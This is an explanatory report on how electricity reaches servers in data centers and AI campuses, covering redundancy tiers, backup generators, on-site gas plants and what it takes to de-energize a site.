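# Power architecture of data centers and how one is shut down

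## How power reaches the servers, and what it means for a site to be off

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the electrical, cooling and network equipment they need. The servers run websites, payment systems, company databases and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimates global data center electricity use at 416 terawatt-hours in 2024 and cites a projection of 946 by 2030. Individual sites are growing too. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for a nonprofit group of grid engineers, projects that most of the growth in electricity demand over the next five years will come from data centers and other large sites that draw between 500 megawatts (MW) and 1.5 gigawatts each.

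Even a short loss of power can cost a data center's owner a lot of money, so designers give a site several sources of electricity and automatic controls that move the load from one to another. The same design makes a data center hard to turn off on purpose, because when someone opens one switch, another source usually takes over. Yet electricians need dead equipment to work on, fire crews want the power off before they spray water, and people in 2026 have debated whether a government could cut the power to an AI system. The meaning of "off" in each case depends on where along the supply someone breaks the circuit.

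### From the substation to the chip

Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, and the heat lost in a cable grows with the square of the current. Utilities therefore carry large amounts of power at high voltage, and data centers lower the voltage in steps as the power gets closer to the chips. Carrying 100 MW takes about 250 amperes in each of a line's three conductors at 230,000 volts (230 kV), but would take about 120,000 amperes at 480 V.

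A large site draws power from a transmission line, typically at 110 kV or more. The line ends at a substation, a fenced yard of transformers and circuit breakers. A transformer has two coils on a shared iron core. Alternating current (AC) in one coil induces a voltage in the other, and the ratio of turns between the coils sets the new voltage. A transformer has no off switch of its own, so circuit breakers on either side disconnect it when a protective relay detects a fault or an operator sends a command.

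The utility owns the line and often the substation. Dominion (2025), a Virginia utility, lists a request for a new 230 kV connection in Stafford County to serve a data center of more than 100 MW. Dominion's two nearest substations lacked the capacity. According to the state's utility regulator, the Virginia State Corporation Commission, Dominion proposed a new substation that would lower 230 kV to 34.5 kV, on land Dominion would obtain. Elsewhere, the boundary between the utility's equipment and the customer's is at a lower voltage. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on the power swings of AI training, describes data centers that receive power at 13.8 kV and lower it in a substation on their own site.

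From the substation, power passes to medium-voltage switchgear, rows of steel cabinets whose circuit breakers divide the supply among buildings and let staff disconnect one part without cutting power to the rest. More transformers near each server hall reduce it to what engineers call low voltage, which can still kill. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives 480 V as typical in the United States and 400 V in Europe and Asia. The power then goes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the electronics and batteries that keep the servers running during a gap between sources, and on to power distribution units. Like the breaker panel in a house, a distribution unit splits one large feed into many circuits, each with its own breaker, so that a short circuit in one server does not cut power to its neighbors.

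Chips run on direct current (DC), so the rack has to convert its AC supply. In the worked example of *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026), a power supply unit turns 240 V AC into 400 V DC and then into roughly 48 to 51 V for distribution inside the rack. Voltage regulators on the server's circuit board lower the voltage further. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as two stages, from 48 V to 12 V and then to below 1 V, with the regulator as close as possible to the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI computation. It has to be close because the load draws hundreds to thousands of amperes at that voltage, as Lee and colleagues point out. Even at 48 V, a 100 kW rack needs over 2,000 amperes, which is one reason designers of AI campuses are moving to 800 V DC.

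| Equipment | Typical voltage | Usual owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission line | 110 kV and above | Utility |
| Substation | Lowers it to 11–35 kV | Utility, sometimes the site |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 11–35 kV | Data center operator |
| Building transformers, low-voltage switchgear | Lower it to 480 V or 400 V | Data center operator |
| UPS and power distribution units | 480 V or 400 V | Data center operator |
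| Rack power supplies | Convert AC to about 48–54 V DC | Owner of the servers |
| Voltage regulators | Lower it to about 1 V or less | Owner of the servers |

### The devices that keep the servers running

The most common UPS in data centers is the double-conversion type. A rectifier turns the incoming AC into DC, an inverter turns that DC back into AC for the servers, and a battery connects to the DC link between them. All of the servers' power normally passes through that link, so if the input fails, the inverter draws on the battery instead and its output continues without a break. Cheaper types interrupt the power briefly. In a standby UPS, according to IEEE's *Uninterruptible power systems*, the inverter stays idle until the supply goes outside its allowed range, then switches on within milliseconds.

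Converting power twice wastes energy, as much as 15 percent in older units, so a double-conversion UPS also has what Meier and colleagues call an eco or bypass mode, in which power skips the converters and flows through an electronic switch. In battery mode, the battery supplies the load. Meier and colleagues also describe how a voltage dip switches a UPS from the grid to its battery. Servers draw constant power, so the current rises as the voltage falls. When the rectifier reaches its current limit, it shuts down, and the site stops drawing from the grid even though the grid may still be live. Once the voltage recovers, the UPS may return the load to the grid within seconds and start recharging the battery.

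Designers size the batteries to cover a gap of minutes. Meier and colleagues list common runtimes of 1 to 2 minutes at the very large sites of the biggest technology companies, 5 minutes at cloud and colocation facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial firms. Some sites replace the central UPS with smaller battery units in the racks, which Lee and colleagues say could save about 10 percent of the energy used in power delivery. Many AI training sites give their servers no UPS at all.

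The batteries carry the load until the backup generators take over. A backup generator is an engine, nearly always diesel, that turns an alternator. It typically needs 10 to 15 seconds to start and take its full load. WHRO (2024), a public broadcaster in Virginia, reported from a study for the state legislature that the state's data centers have dozens of generators per site. Meier and colleagues give a usual minimum run of 20 to 30 minutes, so a site that has switched to its generators tends to stay on them for a while.

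A transfer switch sits between the power sources and the load, and has two inputs and one output. An automatic transfer switch detects the loss of utility voltage, signals the generators to start, waits for their output to stabilize, and then moves the load to them. An interlock normally prevents both inputs from being closed at once, because a generator connected to a dead grid could electrocute the crew repairing it. Many large sites instead use a set of circuit breakers under one controller to do the same job. Static transfer switches use semiconductors instead of moving contacts and switch in a few milliseconds, fast enough for a server to keep running.

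A data center can switch to backup power without anyone ordering it. Siemens' *The quest for 99.999%* quotes a requirement from the Uptime Institute, which issues the best-known rating of data center reliability, that a site's critical systems automatically detect the loss of utility service and respond with on-site supply. When many sites switch at once, the effect on the grid can be very large. On July 22, 2026, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup after a fault on a 230 kV line there, and the grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of demand, according to Henry in *Large Load Risk*.

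The last safeguard is in the server. A diagram in Texas Instruments' *Data centers evolve to meet AI's massive power needs* (2025) shows a conventional rack in which every server tray has two power supplies, either of which can run the tray alone. One supply is plugged into a circuit called A and the other into a circuit called B. At a carefully designed site, the two circuits lead back through separate distribution units to separate UPS units. The supplies normally share the load, but if someone pulls one cord or a fault trips one whole side, the other supply takes the full load and the server keeps running. To shut the server off at the breakers, someone has to identify and open both its A and B breakers.

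### Why cooling has its own supply

Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, and without cooling a hall can overheat in minutes. TestGuy's *Data Center Power Distribution Basics*, a reference page for electrical technicians, explains that the chillers, pumps and fans that remove this heat take their power from separate switchboards. One reason is that large motors draw a surge of current when they start, which would disturb the supply to the servers. Another is that cooling can tolerate a much longer interruption. Equipment built to the computer industry's usual voltage curve survives a complete loss of voltage for about 20 milliseconds, whereas a chilled-water system can go without power until the generators start, especially if it has a tank of cold water in reserve. So designers put the cooling on the generators and usually back up only a small part of it, if any, with batteries.

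The separation also lets staff turn off the servers and leave the cooling on to clear the remaining heat. If they cut the cooling first, the servers keep heating the room until their thermal protection stops them, which is a slow and damaging way to shut them down.

Engineers measure the energy used by cooling and other overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling, puts liquid-cooled AI facilities near 1.10 and traditional designs at about 1.4 to 1.6 in its *integrated design principles*. Meier and colleagues quote similar averages of 1.56 across the industry and 1.09 at Google's own sites.

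### Colocation: one building, several owners

The owner of the power equipment often does not own the computers. In a colocation data center, one company runs the building and its power, while tenants lease space and install their own servers. The operator maintains the switchgear, UPS, generators and cooling, and typically owes its tenants a contractual level of uptime. "Colocation" always refers to this kind of shared building here, but grid engineers also use the word for a large load built next to its own power plant, and Meier and colleagues warn about the confusion.

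Colocation and service providers used 144 of the 416 terawatt-hours that Song and colleagues report for 2024, or about 35 percent. Companies that run data centers only for themselves used 106, and the largest cloud and technology companies used 166.

Control over shutting down the servers is split among the tenant, the operator and the utility. A tenant can stop its own software and shut down its own servers from anywhere, but usually has no authority over the breakers that feed the hall. The operator can open those breakers, but normally has no login to the tenant's machines and so cannot shut them down in an orderly way. The utility can disconnect only its own lines. Where one company owns both the building and the servers, it controls both the breakers and the machines, though often through different departments.

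### An invented campus

This section uses an invented campus with realistic numbers as a worked example, to make the quantities easier to follow.

The invented campus draws 100 MW: 80 MW for the servers and 20 MW for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Its PUE is therefore 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25, between the liquid-cooled and traditional figures. Each of its two utility feeds can carry the full 100 MW alone. The campus also has forty backup generators of 3 MW each. Thirty-three would produce only 99 MW, so it needs 34 and has six to spare.

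Its UPS batteries can carry the full server load for 5 minutes. Five minutes is one-twelfth of an hour, so the energy they must deliver is

80 MW × (5 ÷ 60) h ≈ 6.7 MWh.

Carrying the load through a 15-second generator start would use about 0.33 MWh of that, or 5 percent. The rest is margin for generators that start late or need a second attempt. The batteries do not power the chillers, which stop when the grid fails and restart once the generators are running.

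### Four degrees of "off"

"Off" can describe at least four different conditions of a data center, which differ in what is still live and how easily someone can undo them.

In the mildest case, *the AI job is halted*. The program that was training or running a model has stopped, but the servers are still on and idle. Every breaker between the substation and the chip is still closed. On the invented campus, the servers' demand would drop well below 80 MW but stay far above zero, because idle machines, their memory and their network equipment still draw power. Anyone with the right credentials can restart the job remotely, even from another country.

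In the next state, *the servers are off but their supply is live*. The processors have stopped and the server fans have gone quiet. The cords still carry voltage, so the hall is as electrically dangerous as before. In most servers, a small standby circuit also stays on so that an administrator can start the machine over the network without going to the hall.

A stronger condition is that *a room has no power*. Someone has opened the breakers that feed it on both the A and B sides, so even the standby circuits are off. No command can start a server until someone closes the breakers, by hand or through the building's control system if it can operate them remotely. The condition covers only the room. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* notes that one industry standard requires, and ASHRAE's data center committee recommends, housing UPS units,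 batteries and distribution units in separate spaces away from the servers. A server hall without power can therefore be next to a UPS room at full voltage. Many sites still keep distribution units on the server floor, though, and the incoming side of those units may be live even when the servers have no power.

When the AC supply is cut, batteries in the racks keep feeding the rack's DC bar until they run down or someone disconnects them, so opening the room's breakers does not by itself leave the room without power.

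The strongest condition is that *the site is de-energized and locked out*. De-energized means disconnected from every source of electricity and tested to show that no voltage remains. Locked out means that workers have locked the breakers and valves in the off position, so that nobody can restore power while the locks are on. For the invented campus, this involves both utility feeds, all forty generators and every string of UPS batteries. A charged battery has voltage at its terminals even when the breakers are open, so workers can only isolate it from the rest of the system. The batteries on a fully locked-out campus could therefore still hold up to 6.7 MWh, but no command can turn anything back on until someone comes to the site with a key.

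Cutting the grid supply is not one of the four, although it is probably how most people imagine turning off a data center. If the utility disconnected both feeds to the invented campus, the chillers would stop for some seconds, but the batteries would power the servers while 34 or more generators started, and the AI job would keep running.

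## Redundancy and the Uptime Institute's four tiers

The invented campus can lose both utility feeds and keep its servers on because it has more equipment than it needs. Engineers call this surplus redundancy and describe it in terms of N. Traver's *Mission Related*, a set of slides from the Uptime Institute, defines N as the number of units required to meet the need. Software redundancy, such as a second copy of a program running in another city, does not count.

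### Counting the spares

N depends on the size of the units. The campus needs 34 of its 3 MW generators, so N is 34 for generators. If its UPS consists of 2 MW modules, N is 40 for the UPS, because the servers draw 80 MW. N+1 adds one spare unit to each set. 2N doubles each set, and at a well-designed site each half has its own switchgear and cables, so that a fault in one half cannot spread to the other.

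Distributed redundancy lets a site keep running when a whole power system fails, without paying for two systems that can each carry the full load. In a common version, the designer builds three UPS systems, each able to power half the servers, and plugs every server into two of the three. Normally each system carries a third of the load, about 27 MW on the campus. If one fails, the servers plugged into it draw all their power through their other cord, and the two remaining systems carry 40 MW each. This works only if staff spread the load evenly over the three possible pairs, which is hard for a colocation operator whose tenants choose what to install.

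| Arrangement | 3 MW generators | Spare | 2 MW UPS modules | Spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N | 34 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| N+1 | 35 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Distributed, three systems | 51 | 17 | 60 | 20 |
| 2N | 68 | 34 | 80 | 40 |

The campus's forty generators are N+6 if any generator can supply any building. Suppose instead that the campus consists of four 25 MW buildings, each supplied only by its own generators. Each building needs nine and has a tenth as a spare, which again makes forty. But if two generators fail in the same building, the other eight produce 24 MW, and that building is 1 MW short while the other buildings' three spares, which aren't wired to it, stand idle.

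### What each tier requires

The Uptime Institute created its tier system in the mid-1990s to compare sites by what they can withstand. Each of the four tiers includes the requirements of the tiers below it. The differences are clearest when a main switchboard, a large panel that feeds many circuits, needs replacing.

A Tier I site has what the Uptime Institute (2021) calls basic capacity: a dedicated space for the computers, a UPS, cooling that keeps running after office hours, and a generator. It needs only one power path and no spare units. Staff have to shut the site down to replace the switchboard.

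Tier II adds spare generators, UPS modules, chillers and pumps, and staff can service any of these while the servers run. Only one path may still connect them, though. The Uptime Institute notes in its list of common misconceptions about the tiers that a Tier II site may have to shut down the computer room to service parts such as switchboards, transfer switches, transformers and cables. So replacing the switchboard probably still requires a planned outage.

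Tier III requires a site to be concurrently maintainable, meaning that staff can take any component or any part of a distribution path out of service for planned work without affecting the computers. To replace a switchboard, for example, they move the load to a second path, do the work and move the load back. The requirement applies even to individual valves and electrical panels. Traver adds that the part under repair must be completely de-energized to protect the workers. Most operators build to Tier III, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Matt Stansberry, an Uptime executive, told the publication that one reason is to spare staff from working on live equipment.

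A Tier III site can still have single points of failure, because staff have time to move the load before planned work but not before a failure. If one breaker links two switchboards, for example, staff can isolate either board before working on it, but a short circuit in the breaker might trip both at once.

Tier IV requires a site to be fault tolerant, so that the computers keep running through any single unplanned failure of a component or path. If a switchboard burns out and everything it feeds loses power, the rest of the site must still have N units of everything. The redundant systems must be in physically separate compartments, the controls must respond automatically, and the cooling must not stop. Tier IV does not require 2N. The Uptime Institute states that N+1 can be enough if the designer connects the units to the paths correctly. For example, a site could have three UPS systems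 in separate rooms, with any two systems able to carry the load.

### Why the grid does not count

Utility feeds do not count toward a site's tier. The Uptime Institute explains that, under its standard, the only reliable source of power is the site's own generators, and the grid is an alternative that most owners use because it is cheaper. A site can earn a rating without a grid connection, and a second or third feed does not raise its tier. In a discussion published by Data Center Dynamics, the engineer Rowan Peck quotes the standard as saying that a utility disruption is "not considered a failure, but rather an expected operational condition". The invented campus's rating would therefore depend on how it ran without its two feeds.

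At Tiers III and IV, Traver explains, engineers must size generators by the output the manufacturer allows for unlimited running. Engines rated only for standby use are acceptable at Tiers I and II. Even if a local air-quality permit limits how many hours the engines can legally run, the sizing requirement at Tiers III and IV still applies.

The standard also sets a minimum fuel store of 12 hours at N capacity. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, reported that the rule came from a vote by a committee of 29 data center owners. An engine of this size burns roughly 270 liters of diesel per megawatt-hour, so for the invented campus the minimum is

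100 MW × 12 h × 270 L/MWh ≈ 324,000 liters.

A site that barely meets the standard should run for half a day after losing the grid, and many sites store enough fuel to run longer. ABB, which makes electrical equipment, gives a range of 24 to 72 hours for a generator's tank, and fuel deliveries can extend that.

The Uptime Institute advises against installing an emergency power-off button unless a local code requires it, because people press them by accident. If a Tier III site has one, staff must be able to service it without affecting the servers, and at Tier IV the button's circuit must be fault tolerant. Traver nevertheless lists pressing the button, deliberately or by accident, among the exceptions to Tier IV fault tolerance, along with sabotage and some activations of the fire suppression system. A Tier IV site can therefore have a button that cuts power to the servers when someone presses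 it, as long as a fault in the button's circuit, such as a broken wire, does not.

### Percentages and certificates

Sales material often attaches an availability figure to each tier: 99.671 percent for Tier I, 99.741 for Tier II, 99.982 for Tier III and 99.995 for Tier IV. *Data Center Tiers*, a page by the server maker HPE, converts the last two into 1.6 hours and 26.3 minutes of downtime a year. The figures do not come from the current standard. The Uptime Institute removed all references to expected downtime in 2009, reasoning that how people run a site can affect its availability however good the design is. It also maintains that the figures were never part of the tier definitions.

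A data center described as "certified" may hold any of three Uptime Institute certificates. The first covers only the design documents, so a company could truthfully advertise a Tier III design certificate for a building that no inspector has entered. Design certificates issued since the start of 2014 expire after two years, because they are meant to cover only the period until the building is finished. The second certificate covers the constructed facility, which inspectors visit and test, ending with what the Uptime Institute calls a "pull the plug" test. The third covers operations, including staffing, training and maintenance.

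Data centers may differ substantially from their designs. The Uptime Institute reports that contractors execute more than 85 percent of designs incorrectly. However, it sells the inspections that find these errors and does not explain how serious an error must be to count, so the figure is weak evidence of how many sites would fail.

Many owners build to the standard without getting certified. It is uncertain how many do this, but Uptime wrote in 2021 that tens of thousands of sites had used the standard as a reference, many of them on a "best effort" basis. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* puts the number of awards at just over 4,000, and one site can hold several. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about one in five of those sites has any certificate. It is unclear how many of the others advertise themselves as Tier III. Some companies use labels that are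 not in the system, such as "Tier III plus", or the "Tier 5 Platinum" of the operator Switch.

### Two paths and a shared cause

The case for a second path rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a server has two power paths, and each is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a server with only one path would be without power for 8.76 hours. If the two paths fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

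0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or about 32 seconds a year. The second path has cut the expected downtime by a factor of a thousand.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each path's downtime comes from a cause that takes out both paths together. It might be a faulty controller that operates both transfer switches, or a technician who follows the same wrong instruction on each side. The shared part is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The independent part of each path's downtime is 0.00095, so the chance that both paths are down is now about

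0.00005 + (0.00095 × 0.00095) ≈ 0.000051,

or 27 minutes a year. The shared cause accounts for only a twentieth of each path's failures, but it makes the total outage about fifty times longer.

If the same causes can also disable a third path, adding one would remove nearly all of the 28 seconds of yearly downtime from independent failures but leave the 26 minutes from shared causes untouched. Designers who want a more reliable site therefore have more to gain from finding the shared causes than from buying a third set of equipment. The 5 percent figure is an assumption, and it is very hard to measure for a real site because common failures are rare and often involve something nobody had thought of as shared.

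### What actually takes sites down

The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that half of operators had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. Of the outages that operators described as their most serious, about one in ten was serious or severe.

Power was the main cause of 45 percent of the most recent impactful outages, more than any other cause. The share was 54 percent a year earlier, but only 96 people answered the question in the latest survey, so the drop could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey, 129 people who had dealt with power-related outages could each name up to three common causes. UPS failures were the most common answer at 39 percent, followed by transfer switches at 34 percent and generators at 28 percent.

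A site installs these devices to survive the loss of a source. Uptime does not expect grid failure to be the main cause of outages, because a resilient site should have its own supply. But a grid failure puts the backup equipment to work all at once, and sometimes the transfer fails. The survey shows that a site with a second source can still lose power because of the equipment that connects the source to the servers. It counts causes of outages, not failures per device, so it does not show that a UPS is less reliable than, say, a cable.

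In the 2026 survey, 92 percent of respondents called human error at least a minor contributor to their significant outages, and roughly three in ten called it a major one. The most common form, named by 59 percent, was staff failing to follow procedures. Donnellan and colleagues also find that single points of failure are becoming a less common cause of outages, and interactions between systems a more common one. In late 2025, for instance, a procedural error during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center stopped the chillers and disrupted the CME exchange's global trading systems for 11 hours. A second power path would not have helped those servers, because both paths depended on the same cooling.

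The survey is a limited guide because its respondents are self-selected and classify their own outages. Most AI training sites are also too new to appear much in the results, and their level of backup varies widely.

### What redundancy means for a shutdown

Shutting down a redundant site requires cutting every power path, including those that start automatically. On the hypothetical campus, this means stopping the generators as well as disconnecting both utility feeds. If all forty generators share a common supply, stopping six still leaves enough to power the site. Cutting power downstream at a 2N UPS requires opening the output breakers of both halves.

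The automatic controls also act between the steps. If a crew cuts the utility feeds before disabling the generators' start signal, dozens of engines start and the crew then has to stop them. Someone therefore has to plan the order in advance and know the site's wiring. They can't learn the wiring from the tier rating, since two Tier III sites can have quite different layouts. The standard sets the result and leaves the method to the designer.

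Staff at a Tier III site must be able to isolate every component, which helps in a shutdown because the breakers and valves are already in place and the staff have practice using them. But they normally practice on one path while another stays live. Maintenance at Tiers I and II sometimes requires turning off the whole site, and the Uptime Institute advises anyone building a Tier II facility to consider how staff would coordinate that. Maintenance at Tiers III and IV never does, so staff there may have gone years without a full shutdown or may never have done one.

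## How AI campuses differ from ordinary data centers

The Uptime Institute's tiers suit owners whose computers must never stop. Training an AI model tolerates interruptions better, because the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained model, and can resume from the latest one. AI companies also lose a lot of money while chips wait for electricity. As a result, the builders of AI campuses have moved away from the standard design in opposite directions. Some halls rely on the grid and have little or no backup for the AI chips, while some campuses generate their own electricity and may have no utility feed. Cutting the utility feeds would stop the chips within moments at a hall without backup, but it is not an option at a campus that has no feeds.

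### Halls that rely on the grid

Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta is the clearest example of a hall with little backup. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site's computing equipment at 321 MW. In Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, says the local grid is reliable enough for Microsoft to forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution (the A and B circuits described earlier) "for the GPU fleet". A GPU rack there therefore has one supply, with no generator or UPS behind it.

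The omission of backup power applies only to the GPUs. Guthrie does not describe the power supply to the network switches, storage servers, chillers or pumps, and some of these may well have backup. The site also has energy storage to smooth swings in demand, but Microsoft does not give its size or say how long it could run the GPUs. Cutting the utility feeds would probably stop the GPUs quickly, but other equipment in the building might still have power.

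Guthrie describes the design as capable of "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99 percent availability for the price of 99.9. Over a year, that is 53 minutes of downtime instead of almost nine hours. This is a design goal, not an operating record, and it depends heavily on location. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93 percent, or six hours of downtime a year.

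Training runs stop so often for other reasons that a few grid outages make little difference. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis of the power supply to AI campuses. That is about one every three hours, and nearly all came from routine hardware and software faults. Automated recovery still kept effective training time above 90 percent. Outages matter more for inference, the work of answering users' requests, because customers lose the service as soon as the power fails.

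Meta has also built halls without backup. SemiAnalysis (2025), a research firm, described a fast-built Meta design with lightweight structures, no diesel generators and power from Meta's own substations nearby. By mid-2026, however, Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* described chips in tents in New Albany, Ohio, powered by off-grid plants. The number of other halls without backup is uncertain, but Holbrook and colleagues, who track the expected uptime of more than 30 data center designs, see a clear trend toward less redundancy.

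Removing the backup does not reduce the number of breakers inside the buildings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GPUs in five buildings. Each building has four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards of about 3 MW. A crew cutting the power from inside would therefore have to open 60 main switchboards, whereas the utility could probably cut it with a few breakers at the substation.

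### Campuses that make their own power

A new data center in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, so many developers have decided to build power plants on their own side of the electricity meter, an arrangement called "behind the meter". Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by the research firm Cleanview, counts 59 US data centers that plan to do this, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts (GW). Occam Edge counts only 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW.

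The counts differ partly because Occam Edge includes only campuses where on-site generation is the main supply. It leaves out standby generators and any plant that a utility builds for a customer, such as the roughly 7.5 GW Entergy is building for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Thomas counts any site that plans generation behind the meter, however early the plan. Of the 59 projects, 33 are only announcements or early-stage plans, and these make up 60 percent of the capacity.

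This probably does not explain the whole gap. Thomas lists a Utah campus by the developer Joule that would generate all its own power and reach 12 GW at full size. That is more than Occam Edge's entire total, so Occam Edge must leave the campus out or count only an early phase. The two lists are hard to reconcile because Occam Edge does not name all twelve of its projects. Both totals are far above the roughly 2 GW that Thomas found operating at four projects in mid-2026. Thomas expected about 3 GW by the end of the year.

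Holbrook and colleagues classify sites by how they connect to the grid. At an ordinary, grid-supplied site, on-site generation is only a backup. At a grid-parallel site, both the grid and the site's own plant can supply the servers. One of their examples is a 1,000 MW data center with a 1,200 MW plant and permission to import 250 MW. Cutting the grid connection would leave all the servers on, while stopping the plant would leave enough grid power for a quarter of the load.

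An export-only site is allowed to sell electricity to the grid but not to draw from it to run its servers. Its circuits still connect to the grid through the power plant, even though the site can look independent on paper. The ban on imports restricts how the site operates, but the line at the boundary is live regardless. Only an off-grid site has no operating connection to the grid.

### Turbines, batteries and gas at Colossus

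The largest operating examples are the two Colossus sites of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, had no utility power in May 2026, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Its electricity came from gas turbines on the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and medium-voltage lines carried it to the data center buildings. When the NAACP sought an emergency injunction against the turbines, the company answered that the computers could not yet run on any other power source.

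Cleanview counted 59 turbines, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW, in satellite images from mid-May. Occam Edge, which obtained the state regulator's files, gives 60 trailer-mounted rental units and 1.445 GW. The turbines burn natural gas and depend on the supply at Southaven, because the data center has only a small domestic gas line. In April 2026, Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* reported that xAI's off-grid plant was also getting rows of Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, next to the turbines.

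Someone could therefore interrupt the supply to Colossus 2 at the gas line, at the turbines or at the cables between the plant and the computers. Closing the gas line would leave the Megapacks connected. Disconnecting the cables would cut off both the turbines and the Megapacks, but not any batteries inside the data center.

The regulator's files also show how quickly a list of power sources can go out of date. The permit Mississippi approved in March 2026 covers 41 permanent turbines, but the turbines running at the time were a separate rental fleet of several makes, so a shutdown plan based on the permit would have listed the wrong ones. The May inventory is probably out of date too, because the first rented units were due to reach the state's twelve-month limit for portable equipment in August 2026 and the permanent plant was under construction around them.

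Colossus 1, also in Memphis, started on mobile gas generators and now runs in parallel with the grid. Cleanview estimates that it has 300 MW of grid power, 12 turbines producing roughly 198 MW, and 119 Megapacks with about 120 MW. The battery figure is uncertain because Cleanview's own timeline lists 168 Megapacks and 324 MW a year earlier.

Other developers plan to use many smaller machines. The Stargate Frontier campus in Texas is due to have 620 gas engines, and Meta's El Paso site is due to have 813 generators of 450 kW each. By comparison, the invented campus has forty backup generators. Closing one valve on a common gas line might stop hundreds of engines at once, but it might not be enough, because reliable fuel systems may need independent gas feeds, stored liquefied gas or engines that can burn a second fuel, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

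### When the turbines failed in Virginia

In July 2026 a data center in Sterling, Virginia, lost its main on-site supply and kept running on diesel. The site, Vantage VA2, runs on eight 16.5 MW gas turbines, which total 132 MW and supply 96 MW of computing equipment. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes an underground pipeline that brings the gas and lists no large batteries. The site also has 40 emergency diesel generators that could produce another 110 MW, plus nine older diesels and two black-start diesels, for a total of 51 diesel engines. A black-start generator can start a power plant when no other power is available, so VA2 could restart from a complete blackout without the grid.

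VA2 normally has turbines to spare. In Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment* (2026), the state's environmental regulator reports 47,768 hours of turbine operation in 2025, adding all eight machines together. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so on average

47,768 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 5.5

turbines were running. The failure of one turbine should not have mattered much.

But on July 16 the site ran on its diesel generators for almost 24 hours, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*. Vantage attributed this to a power failure. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported that the gas turbines at an off-grid Virginia site went offline for 24 hours. It did not name the site, but the details match VA2. Neither outlet gave a cause for the failure. The loss of the whole turbine supply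 suggests a fault in something the turbines share, such as the gas line, the controls or a switchboard. It is also unclear whether any servers lost power during the switch to diesel.

Michael Rolband, the regulator's director, told a neighbor who complained about the noise and fumes that the agency had no authority to stop the generators during such an emergency. Deliberately closing VA2's gas supply would probably have the same effect as the July failure. The turbines would stop, the diesels would start, and the servers would keep running until the diesel ran out.

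When a turbine fails at a well-designed campus, other on-site systems respond before the reserve engines do. According to Occam Edge, storage in the servers responds within milliseconds, the UPS in under a second, large batteries within seconds and spare generators over minutes. The controls would respond in much the same way if someone deliberately stopped a turbine.

Large batteries can make up for most of a sudden loss of generation. When Kauai, Hawaii, lost a power plant that was carrying 60 percent of the island's load, batteries at four other plants responded within 50 milliseconds, and the utility had to disconnect less than 4 percent of customer demand. At a 350 MW gas plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio, the developer plans batteries that can deliver 339 MW and store 678 megawatt-hours. Fully charged, they could supply nearly all of the plant's output for two hours after the gas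 stopped, if the controls allowed it.

A site running only on batteries is also hazardous for the people shutting it down. Circuit breakers detect a short circuit by its surge of current. According to Holbrook and colleagues, engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their rated current into a short circuit, but the electronics of batteries and fuel cells limit that current to roughly 1.2 to 2 times the rated level. Conventional breakers might not trip at such a low current, so once the turbines have stopped, the crew cannot assume that the remaining protection will interrupt a short circuit.

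### Why training makes demand swing

An ordinary data center runs many small jobs that start and stop at different times, so its total demand changes slowly. In large-scale training, tens of thousands of GPUs work on the same step together. Each one calculates how the model should change, based on its share of the data. Then they all pause to combine their results, drawing much less power until the next step begins. In an example from *EasyRider*, a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, and the change takes milliseconds.

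Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power demand that changes in large steps every few seconds, drops steeply when the cluster saves a checkpoint, and shoots back up tens of seconds later. Inference does not create similar patterns.

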